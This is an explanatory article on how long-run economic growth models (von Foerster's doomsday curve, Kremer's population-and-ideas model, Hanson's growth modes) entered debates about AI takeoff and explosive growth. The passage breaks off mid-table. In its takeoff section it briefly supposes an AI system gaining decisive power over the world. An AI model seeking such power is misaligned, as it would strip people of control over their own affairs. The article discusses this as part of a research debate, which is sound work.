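# Hyperbolic growth, growth modes and explosive growth: how economic history entered arguments about AI takeoff

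## Growth rates, doubling times and what is meant by takeoff

Research on very long-run economic growth is about how fast human population and production have risen over thousands of years, and why. Since 1960 a handful of writers have fitted simple curves to that record and asked whether growth will speed up again. The first of them looked only at population. Around 2000 writers began to consider economic output too, along with machines that might do the work of people. From 2008 the question became part of an argument about whether very capable AI would transform the world gradually, with plenty of warning in the economic statistics, or in one sudden step. The argument uses a few ideas from growth economics, and much of the disagreement is about which of them will still hold once machines can do most kinds of work.

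### Exponential and superexponential growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate, and it is usually easier to think about. An economy that grows by 3.5 per cent a year doubles in about 20 years, while one that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles in a little over two and a half. After 20 years, the first economy is twice its original size and the second is about 190 times its original size. The exact formula for the doubling time is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate. For small rates, 70 divided by the percentage is close enough.

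Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant. *Exponential growth is the baseline*, an essay on the history of technology blog The Roots of Progress, gives the example of an economy that invests 10 per cent of its resources in growth each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested. The net gain is 3 per cent a year, whatever the economy's size. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis gives equal space to each tenfold increase.

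Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, and on the same graph the line bends upwards. People often confuse this with exponential growth, which also seems to accelerate because 3 per cent of a large economy is more dollars than 3 per cent of a small one. Exponential growth, however, has a constant doubling time. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, compiled a series of world output for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found that the bigger the economy became, the faster on average it doubled. His colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, identified the dates at which growth in that series first passed certain rates. The doubling times below are calculated from those rates.

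| Annual growth of world output | Doubling time | First exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per cent | about 2,300 years | 5000 BCE |
| 0.3 per cent | about 230 years | 1400 |
| 3 per cent | about 23 years | shortly after 1900 |
| 30 per cent | under 3 years | not yet |

The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent a year, Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth", within decades. He calls this extrapolation naive and contrasts it with the record of the richest countries, where output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up.

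In hyperbolic growth, which is one form of superexponential growth, the growth rate rises as a power of the size reached, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Other forms stay finite forever. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that a model of population and technology published by the demographer Ronald Lee in 1988 can produce curves that grow faster and faster without ever reaching infinity.

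### World product and where the early figures come from

World product, often written GWP for gross world product, is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and for differences in what a dollar buys in each country. Much of the historical work uses 1990 dollars adjusted for these differences. Roodman puts world product in 2019 at $74 trillion in this unit, twice its level in 2000.

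The figures for recent decades come from national accounts. Our World in Data, for example, uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them back using growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison gave world totals as far back as the year 1, but for only a few dates before 1820. For earlier periods, nothing resembling national accounts exists, so economists rely on a short cut.

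World product equals population times average output per person, and for most of history output per person hardly changed. If most families live near subsistence and somebody finds a better way to grow wheat, there is at first more food for each person. Then more children survive, the population rises, and output per person falls back to about where it started. Economists call this pattern Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. Where it holds, multiplying population by a subsistence level of output per person gives a rough estimate of world product. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people at $400 each, or $1.6 billion. Maddison's averages for later dates are not much higher, at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Over those 11,500 years, output per person rose by about 40 per cent, while population grew from 4 million to roughly 425 million.

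In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the economist Brad De Long noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, population grew faster when people were richer. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more output per person. He used this relation to estimate output per person in ancient centuries from estimates of population growth. He then multiplied all growth in output per person since 1800 by four, to allow for new kinds of goods that older price comparisons miss. By his own account, the fourfold figure was somewhat arbitrary. World product in 10,000 BC comes to $0.37 billion with the adjustment and $1.38 billion without it.

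Roodman dropped both devices. He argued that goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an unknown amount, and that a relation observed while the world was escaping the Malthusian pattern may be weak evidence about the millennia spent inside it. Under his simpler method, a series for world product before about 1500 is very nearly a population series in different units. A curve that fits one will come close to fitting the other, so the two should not count as separate evidence. The reliability of the population figures is itself disputed.

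After 1800, population growth is no longer a good approximation of growth in world product, because output per person begins to climb. World product grows at roughly the rate of population growth plus the rate of growth in output per person, which combines progress in the leading countries, which economists call the frontier, with catching up by the rest. World product can therefore grow by 3.5 per cent a year while frontier output per person grows by 2 per cent. Writers who stress how steady modern growth has been usually mean frontier output per person, while those who stress acceleration usually mean world product.

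### Production functions, accumulable inputs and returns to scale

To explain growth rather than describe it, economists start from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual inputs are capital (machines and buildings), labour, and technology in the sense of know-how, as opposed to the devices that embody it. A common version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

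where Y is output, A technology, K capital and L labour. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in rich countries.

Doubling capital alone, with α at one third, raises output by only 26 per cent. Returns to capital diminish because, as Davidson explains, the workers eventually have their hands full with the machines they already have. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, since one could build and staff a copy of every factory. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Doubling technology as well makes each factory twice as productive, so output quadruples. These increasing returns depend on ideas being non-rival, a property the economist Paul Romer stressed in 1990. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same design as the first.

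Whether growth speeds up also depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that their stock rises when output rises. Capital is accumulable because its yearly change in the standard equation is sY − δK, where s is the share of output reinvested and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Labour was accumulable in the Malthusian world, where more food meant more people, until the demographic transition, after which richer societies had fewer children. Technology is accumulable if a larger economy produces more new ideas, either because it pays for more research or because it feeds more people who might have them.

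Roodman illustrates the effect with a toy economy that starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In each generation, every input that can accumulate grows by the amount of output. The table is for a version with only the three inputs above, no wear and tear, and α equal to one third.

| What accumulates | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital only | 1 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.68 |
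| Capital and labour | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Capital, labour and technology | 1 | 4 | 36 | 1,764 |

Growth fades if only capital increases. It is exponential if labour increases too, and if technology also improves, output multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49.

The toy economy makes research too easy because each unit of spending always buys the same amount of new technology. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, growth accelerates only if increasing returns are strong enough to outweigh that difficulty. Roodman finds that they are, under broadly plausible assumptions, as long as every input accumulates. Davidson finds that they are too weak for realistic values when capital and technology accumulate but labour does not, and he uses this to explain why growth stopped accelerating after the demographic transition. The two results are compatible, and together they imply that acceleration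 depends largely on whether labour accumulates.

Most textbook growth models take some growth rates as given. Robert Solow's model, from the 1950s, treats labour and technology as exogenous, meaning that they grow at fixed rates chosen by the economist, and output settles into steady growth. Roodman objects that such a model produces steady growth only because the economist assumed it. Models that explain all their inputs, which economists call endogenous, almost never produce steady growth.

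### Whether machines can stand in for people

If a machine could do everything that a worker does, the supply of labour would in effect become accumulable again, because factories could build more of it. Economists measure how close the world is to that point with the elasticity of substitution. For capital and labour, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. The simplest production function that allows any value of it is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

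Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use this form with a technology term attached to each input. An example shows why an elasticity of 1 is a dividing line. If labour stays at 1 while capital grows from 1 to 1,000, the result depends on ρ. When ρ is −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5, output rises from 0.5 to 0.999 and can never pass 1, however many machines are added, because labour is scarce. When ρ is 0.5, which gives an elasticity of 2, output rises from 4 to about 1,064 and keeps rising as long as capital does. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. At the upper extreme, where ρ is 1, the inputs add up, Y = K + L, and a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker.

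According to the 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is currently no higher than 1. They take the central question to be whether and when AI will raise it enough for capital to drive growth by itself. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, machines that build machines are enough for exponential growth. If each generation of machines is also better at building the next, growth becomes superexponential. The same formula can be applied to tasks instead of capital and labour. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, a few tasks that machines cannot do may limit how much the others can add to output.

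### Takeoff

In writing about AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to a dominant one. Estimates of its length range from days to decades. Writers also disagree over whether takeoff would be continuous, meaning that weaker AI would have transformed the economy before the most powerful AI exists. The older term for a continuous takeoff is "slow takeoff", which misleads newcomers because growth would still be fast by present standards. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the present rate. Takeoff also differs from explosive growth, which refers only to output. World output might grow by 30 per cent a year without any one system or company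 in control, and an AI system might in principle gain decisive power with little change in output.

### The main texts in order

- 1960: Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fit a curve to 2,000 years of world population, and it reaches infinity in November 2026.
- 1993: the economist Michael Kremer takes the population record back a million years and explains the acceleration by a feedback between people and ideas.
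- 1998 to 2000: De Long publishes his series for world product, and the economist Robin Hanson uses it to describe history as a succession of exponential "growth modes", first in Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, and then in a revision of 2000.
- 2008: Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debate whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world.
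- 2017 to 2018: Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones work AI into standard growth models, and Christiano argues that takeoff would be continuous and visible in world output.
- 2020 to 2021: Roodman fits a growth model with random shocks to twelve thousand years of world product, and Davidson asks whether AI could bring explosive growth by 2100.
- 2023: Trammell and Korinek gather the economic models into one framework, and Davidson publishes a second report, on the speed of takeoff.
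- 2026: Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that tasks resistant to automation would delay or tame an acceleration.

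## Hyperbolic growth and the feedback between people and ideas

### How a curve reaches infinity at a finite date

Most of the arguments about accelerating growth start from one equation. If y is the size of a population or an economy, then

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where s sets the pace and B, the growth exponent, sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. When B is 0, the growth rate is always s, which is ordinary exponential growth. When B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

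The growth rate is the yearly change, dy/dt, divided by y. The equation therefore says that dy/dt = s × y^(1+B), and integrating it gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

where y₀ is the size at the start and t is the number of years since. If B is above 0, the right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so at some date it hits zero. The left-hand side can only be zero if y is infinite. Solving for that date gives t = 1 / (B × s × y₀^B), and since s × y₀^B is just the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. With B = 1 and growth of 2.5 per cent a year, that is 1/0.025, or 40 years.

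Under the same rule, each doubling of y multiplies its growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 20 years. If B = 1, the later ones take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and the infinite series adds up to 40 years. If B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last (20 years, 13.7, 9.3, 6.4 and so on), and the total is 20/(1 − 0.683), or about 63 years. If B = 0.1, y still reaches infinity, but only after about 300 years.

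The 20 years in this example is the actual doubling time, with growth speeding up along the way. An economy that would take 20 years to double if growth stayed at its present rate is growing at about 3.5 per cent a year. With B = 1, it would double in 14 years and reach infinite output 29 years from the start.

The solution can also be written as y = constant / (time left)^(1/B), which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales for both size and time left. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives world population as a constant divided by the time left (B = 1 in the notation used here), and world product between the years 1 and 1973 as a constant divided by the square of the time left (B = 0.5).

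### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, were the first to fit this curve to the human population. They worked in a department of electrical engineering, and Heinz von Foerster, at the University of Illinois, was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. An animal population, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, usually grows and then levels off, because crowding makes each animal less likely to survive and breed. They argued that this might not hold for creatures that can communicate, because these can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at the game. So they let the growth rate rise with population instead of falling.

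They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out any that looked like copies of one another. Fitting the curve by least squares gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. The exponent 0.99, with a stated error of 0.009, corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so each doubling uses up roughly half of the time that remains. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7 per cent.

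The date at which the formula reaches infinity had a stated error of 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The fraction 0.87 falls in the middle of November, and 13 November 2026 is a Friday. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) points out that it is also von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that a forecaster at Charlemagne's court who knew the formula would have missed the date by no more than 300 years, and one in Napoleon's time by no more than 30. If the formula is run backwards, it gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single person, "Adam", 200 billion years ago, which is several times the age of the universe.

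Alongside its jokes, the paper made an argument about population policy. Optimists of the time thought technology would keep feeding a growing population, while pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues sided with the optimists on food, since technology had kept up for a hundred generations, but concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social thermostat that would hold the population steady by reducing family size to just over two children.

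Two weeks later, Science News ran *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), and the following March *Science* printed letters from Robertson, Bond and colleagues, with a reply, in *Doomsday* (1961). Readers could not tell how serious the paper was. For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that von Foerster had also been confused. He had written a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, learned at the last moment that the letter was a spoof, and hurriedly revised his reply. MacEachern reads the paper as cybernetics applied to people, in which a species organised well enough to escape famine and disease has lost the usual checks on its growth and has to supply its own.

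The day has now passed. Here are the formula's values beside the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades this was a very good forecast. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, half-way to the date. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), however, dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. Both can be right, because the growth rate fell below the formula's rate well before the population fell below the formula's figure. In the 1960s the world's population grew by 2.0 per cent a year, faster than the formula required. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8 per cent a year when the formula required about 2.4, but it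 had built up enough of a lead to stay above the curve until the mid-1990s.

The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, around the time von Foerster's paper came out. Joel Cohen, a mathematician and biologist who has long studied human population, remarked that von Foerster's picture was right at just the moment it stopped being right, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur.

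*Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026), by a writer on science policy, is the most critical retrospective and was published on the predicted doomsday. About 25 years ago, Pielke and his colleagues drew up five conditions under which a prediction is likely to help people make decisions, and he finds that the doomsday forecast met none of them. One condition is that users know how accurate similar forecasts have been. The 7 per cent figure didn't provide this, because it measured how closely the curve fit past data. But Pielke also credits the forecast with being conditional: population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had. On that reading, the forecast showed that the trend, which has since ended, could not last another century.

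The paper later came up in writing about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander retold the story of von Foerster's equation in an essay read aloud on SSC Podcast (2019), and credited most of the essay's good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and colleagues offered a curve and a suggestion about coalitions, but they did not explain how extra people make a population grow faster. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offered an explanation, built mostly from other people's ideas.

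Kremer took from Thomas Malthus the limit that food sets on population, and from Paul Romer the non-rivalry of ideas. The economist Julian Simon, and Simon Kuznets before him, had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Ronald Lee had already built a model in 1988 in which technology raises population and population raises technology. Kremer followed Lee's construction but gave a different reason why population raises technology. Lee, following the economist Ester Boserup, had supposed that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer objected that if need drove invention, it should have slowed as people grew richer, whereas over most of history income and the pace of invention rose together. In his version, each person has a fixed chance of thinking of something useful, regardless of need.

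The model begins with a production function for a farming economy:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α now applies to population rather than capital. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1, and output per person is then A × p^(α−1). It falls as population rises because more people are working the same land.

The Malthusian step fixes a level of output per person, ȳ, at which population holds steady. In the simple version population adjusts instantly, so it always stands at the level that technology can support:

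p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer uses one third as a generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners. At that value, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

Next come the ideas. If g is the research productivity of one person, and everyone can eventually use what anyone invents, then

growth rate of A = g × p

The Malthusian equation also implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

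growth rate of p = (g/(1−α)) × p

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1 and s = g/(1−α). Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that growth rises with population size, but Kremer derived this from two assumptions that one can check separately.

The model applies to the world as a whole, or to any region within which ideas spread, and not to single countries. In Kremer's example, Belgium is richer than Zaire because it makes better use of technology mostly invented elsewhere. He also addressed the objection that China and India had huge populations and, for a long time, little modern research. If people invent more when they are richer, adding a billion people could slow invention by lowering everyone's income. In the Malthusian setting, though, population rises because technology has improved, so income stays the same and the extra people produce more ideas.

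A more serious worry is that ideas may get harder to find. Charles Jones had proposed in 1992 a research equation that allows for this, and in its general form it reads

dA/dt = g × p^ψ × A^φ

where ψ says how much research rises with the number of people and φ says how much existing knowledge helps in making more. The simple model sets both to 1. In general the growth exponent for population becomes

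B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

Suppose that each person's inventions add a fixed amount to technology, however advanced it already is, so that ψ = 1 and φ = 0. Each inventor's percentage contribution then shrinks as technology advances. With α at two thirds, B is still two thirds, and the curve still goes to infinity in finite time, because each 1% gain in technology raises the population by about 3%. This result depends entirely on the Malthusian link between technology and population.

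### A million years of data

To test the model, Kremer gathered population figures for as much of history as possible. He took the figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, earlier ones from estimates by Edward Deevey, and later ones mainly from United Nations statistics. The table gives a selection. Each growth rate covers the period from the date shown to the next date in his full list. The last column is calculated from the other two and would be constant if the growth rate were exactly proportional to population.

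| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year (per cent) | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

Population rises about 24,000-fold from the first row to 1960, while the last column varies by a factor of only about seven. The selected rows make the fit look better than it is, because Kremer's list also includes periods of no growth, such as 200 to 400 and 1600 to 1650, and a fall in population in the century of the Black Death.

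His main regression relates the population growth rate, in per cent, to population, in billions, over 37 periods. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth. If technology had advanced independently of population, the coefficient should have been zero. Taken literally, the coefficient implies that population would grow from 3,019 million in 1960 to infinity in 63 years. That puts the date at 2023, well within von Foerster's margin of error.

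A regression like this depends heavily on its last few points, when both population and growth were far higher than ever before. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the coefficient barely changed, at 0.50, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 per cent. Starting at 200 BC gave a coefficient of 0.54, and three other population series gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. Random errors in the old figures should bias the result against his hypothesis, since an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too fast for so small a population. Systematic errors need not have this effect, and later critics have challenged the data on that ground.

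He also estimated the exponent from the data. His estimates of B ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the series stopped in 1960, and he advised treating them with caution. Later refits of von Foerster's equation have been about as imprecise, with exponents between 0.7 and 1, which correspond to a B between 1 and 1.4. The sources agree that growth sped up as population rose, but how steeply it did so is much less certain, and the date at which population would become infinite depends on that steepness.

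Much the same population figures can support quite different accounts of growth. Kremer presented his model as one of continuous acceleration and contrasted it with theories that have sharp breaks between stagnation and growth. Hanson (2000) used separate exponential modes instead of a hyperbola. His population figures from 10,000 BC onwards come from the same atlas, by way of De Long, but for earlier dates he used more recent estimates than Deevey's.

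### The islands

A correlation over time cannot show that people cause ideas, because each invention might make the next one easier, with population growing as a result. Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on research, φ would have to be about 4, and doubling technology would then make its growth rate eight times higher. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration. Kremer admitted that φ might have been high in the past and dropped only recently, so he wanted another kind of evidence.

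He found it in the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC the melting ice raised the seas and cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If all five regions started with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more people, and on Kremer's account they should have pulled ahead. This was the position around 1500, when ships were bringing them back into contact:

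| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions' technology ranked in the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. The Tasmanians had neither of these tools and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

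I would not lean too hard on those odds.

There are only five cases, and land area may matter for reasons other than the number of inventors, since a larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's model also matched the actual population densities less closely than it matched their ranking. He set research productivity so that the model gave the Old World its actual density in 1500, which required a value about six times higher than his regressions implied. The model then correctly kept Australia and Tasmania close to their starting density, at about 0.03 people per square kilometre, but it gave the Americas 0.056, less than a sixth of the actual figure. These cases are decent evidence that the feedback existed before the industrial revolution, but weak evidence of how strong it was.

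### What an infinity can mean

Kremer noted in a footnote that his simple equation would produce an infinite population in finite time. His fuller model doesn't, because he drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. People can only have children so fast, so as technology speeds up, population growth begins to lag behind it and output per person starts to climb. Kremer also adds the observation that population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the better off, so it slows once income passes a turning point. The hyperbola is thus an approximation that works only while technology grows slowly compared with human reproduction, and as growth accelerates, that condition eventually stops holding.

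A model that ends in infinity can still be informative. The infinity is a sign that at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before the date arrives, and the formula gives a rough limit on how long they can all hold. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette turned this into a method in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). They fitted curves of this family, with added oscillations that get faster as the date approaches, to world population and to economic and financial indices. Both fits gave a critical time of 2052, give or take ten years. They explained the shared date by feedback among population, capital and technology, which can together produce an explosion even when none of them would do so alone. They interpreted the date as a transition to qualitatively new behaviour, smoothed out in practice because the world is finite, and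 they thought humanity might already have entered it.

Their reading avoids the absurdity of infinite people, but it has two weaknesses. Their date is 25 years later than von Foerster's, a gap wider than the two stated margins of error combined, so those margins leave out much of the uncertainty about which curve to fit. The prediction of a "change of regime" is also hard to get wrong, because a collapse, a levelling off or a jump to faster growth would all count as one. For population, the change turned out to be a fall in birth rates, which von Foerster's equation gave no reason to expect. Kremer's model does give a reason, because above a certain income more output no longer brings more people, which breaks the feedback loop.

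## Hanson's growth modes

Hanson saw long stretches of steady growth separated by jumps to a much faster rate, rather than the one long acceleration Kremer saw. In 1960 Edward Deevey had already plotted human population as three surges, for toolmaking, farming and industry, and in 1994 Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer had speculated that a fourth, of "information", might be starting. Hanson fitted an equation to the surges and used the size of past jumps to forecast the next one. According to Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy, he was also the first to study economic output rather than population over such a long period.

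### What a growth mode is

A growth mode is a long period of roughly constant exponential growth that ends when a faster mode takes over. Hanson also suggested how a faster mode might begin. Many things inside an economy grow faster than the economy does, and nearly all of them slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match it. On this view, only a handful of changes in history were fundamental, and the rest either mattered little or were bound to happen at about the time they did.

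If that is right, the next mode should exist on a small scale well before it affects total growth, and it should be growing at about the speed the whole economy will later reach. Hanson looked for a forerunner of industry and found one in counts of scientific activity. The number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He suggested, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode rests on specialists who spread knowledge through networks. The match is weak evidence because there were several such counts to choose from, and one of them was likely to fit the economy's later growth rate. Important discoveries, for example, doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers doubled every 10.

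Hanson had also used "mode" in another sense. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) describes a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits the return on investment, and a fast mode, in which the world's wealth limits how much there is to invest. These modes differ in their causes, whereas those in the long-run paper differ only in their growth rates, which makes it harder to say when a new one has begun.

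### Four exponentials

Hanson used De Long's preferred series but replaced Deevey's population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC with two newer ones: about 10,000 people at 2 million BC, based on genetic evidence, and half a million at 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points and measures world product by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

Hanson's doubling time of about 230,000 years for the hunting mode therefore depends only on the dates and population sizes at its start and end. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million by 10,000 BC takes between eight and nine doublings. For the time in between, the geneticists Hanson followed had said only that they could not reject exponential growth.

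His first model adds four exponential terms, each with its own starting level and doubling time. The slowest term starts largest, and each faster one eventually overtakes it. The speed-up in the table is the ratio of successive doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 times |
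| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times |

The average error of Hanson's model was 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Hanson fitted the logarithm of output, and these are presumably percentages of the logarithm, since the actual record has swings far larger than 2 per cent. Most of the model's error came from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

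Some of this advantage comes from flexibility, because the four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. Eight is not many for 54 data points, but points on the same centuries-long swing are not independent, and Hanson gave no formal test of whether the better fit justified the extra numbers. Still, the comparison shows that a simple hyperbola does not fully capture this series.

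### Three exponentials and two transitions

The term with the 58-year doubling time bothered Hanson because he could not say what it was. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. So he dropped it and replaced the plain sum with the CES form used in production functions:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a, the transition power, controls how suddenly one gives way to the other. When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. The switch is very gradual when a is near 0 and becomes sharper as a rises, until in the limit output equals whichever term is larger. Hanson combined hunting with farming using one power, then combined the result with industry using another. With three starting levels, three doubling times and two powers, this model also has eight adjustable numbers.

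| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of world product | Transition power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times (over animal brains) | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

The powers are easier to understand through growth rates. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. With Hanson's numbers, the weight on farming rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, which is less than three farming doubling times. The weight on industry makes the same rise in about 430 years, which is nearly 70 industrial doubling times. The change to industry therefore took fewer years, but it was much more gradual relative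 to the new mode's doubling time.

Hanson's explanation was that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. He called farming and industry complements, though economists usually use that word for elasticities of substitution below 1, and a power of 0.094 corresponds to an elasticity of 1.1.

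The modes are hard to identify with sectors of the economy. If industry only overtakes the old mode in 2020, much of what people made in factories and offices in 2000 must belong to the "farming" term, as Hanson pointed out. The terms also cannot be the outputs of two parts of the economy, because at a power of 0.094, two equal terms combine into a total about 1,600 times as large as either.

The doubling time of 6.3 years is also a projection. The fitted curve gives a doubling time of about 27 years in 1900 and 14 in 2000, and it comes close to 6.3 only in the twenty-third century. Hanson's later essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* still described the world as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, but growth has not sped up toward that rate since. De Long's fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods also makes growth after 1800 look faster than it does in an unadjusted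 series.

The three-mode model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, and its total squared error was 8.5 per cent smaller than that of the four exponentials. The two models fit about equally well, but they give very different accounts of how growth speeds up. Every jump in the growth rate is more than a hundredfold in the three-mode model, while the last two jumps in the four-exponential model are about fifteenfold and fourfold. Hanson's best-known forecast depends on a regularity that appears only if the 58-year term is a by-product of a slow transition.

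### Forecasting the next mode

Hanson based his forecast on how much faster each new mode is than the last and how much the economy grows before the next one arrives. He assumed that each quantity takes a new value at every transition, drawn from a distribution that stays the same, so past values can be used to estimate future ones.

Because Hanson had so few transitions between growth modes, he added an earlier case from biology. Since the Cambrian explosion 550 million years ago, the largest animal's body mass had doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years. He conceded that this is not obviously growth in world product, but said that human-like economies could not arise until brains reached human size.

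An industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing it by the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of roughly 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", though his estimates of the dates were much less precise.

| Model | What is assumed to repeat | Arrival of the next mode | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
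| Four exponentials | Growth of world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
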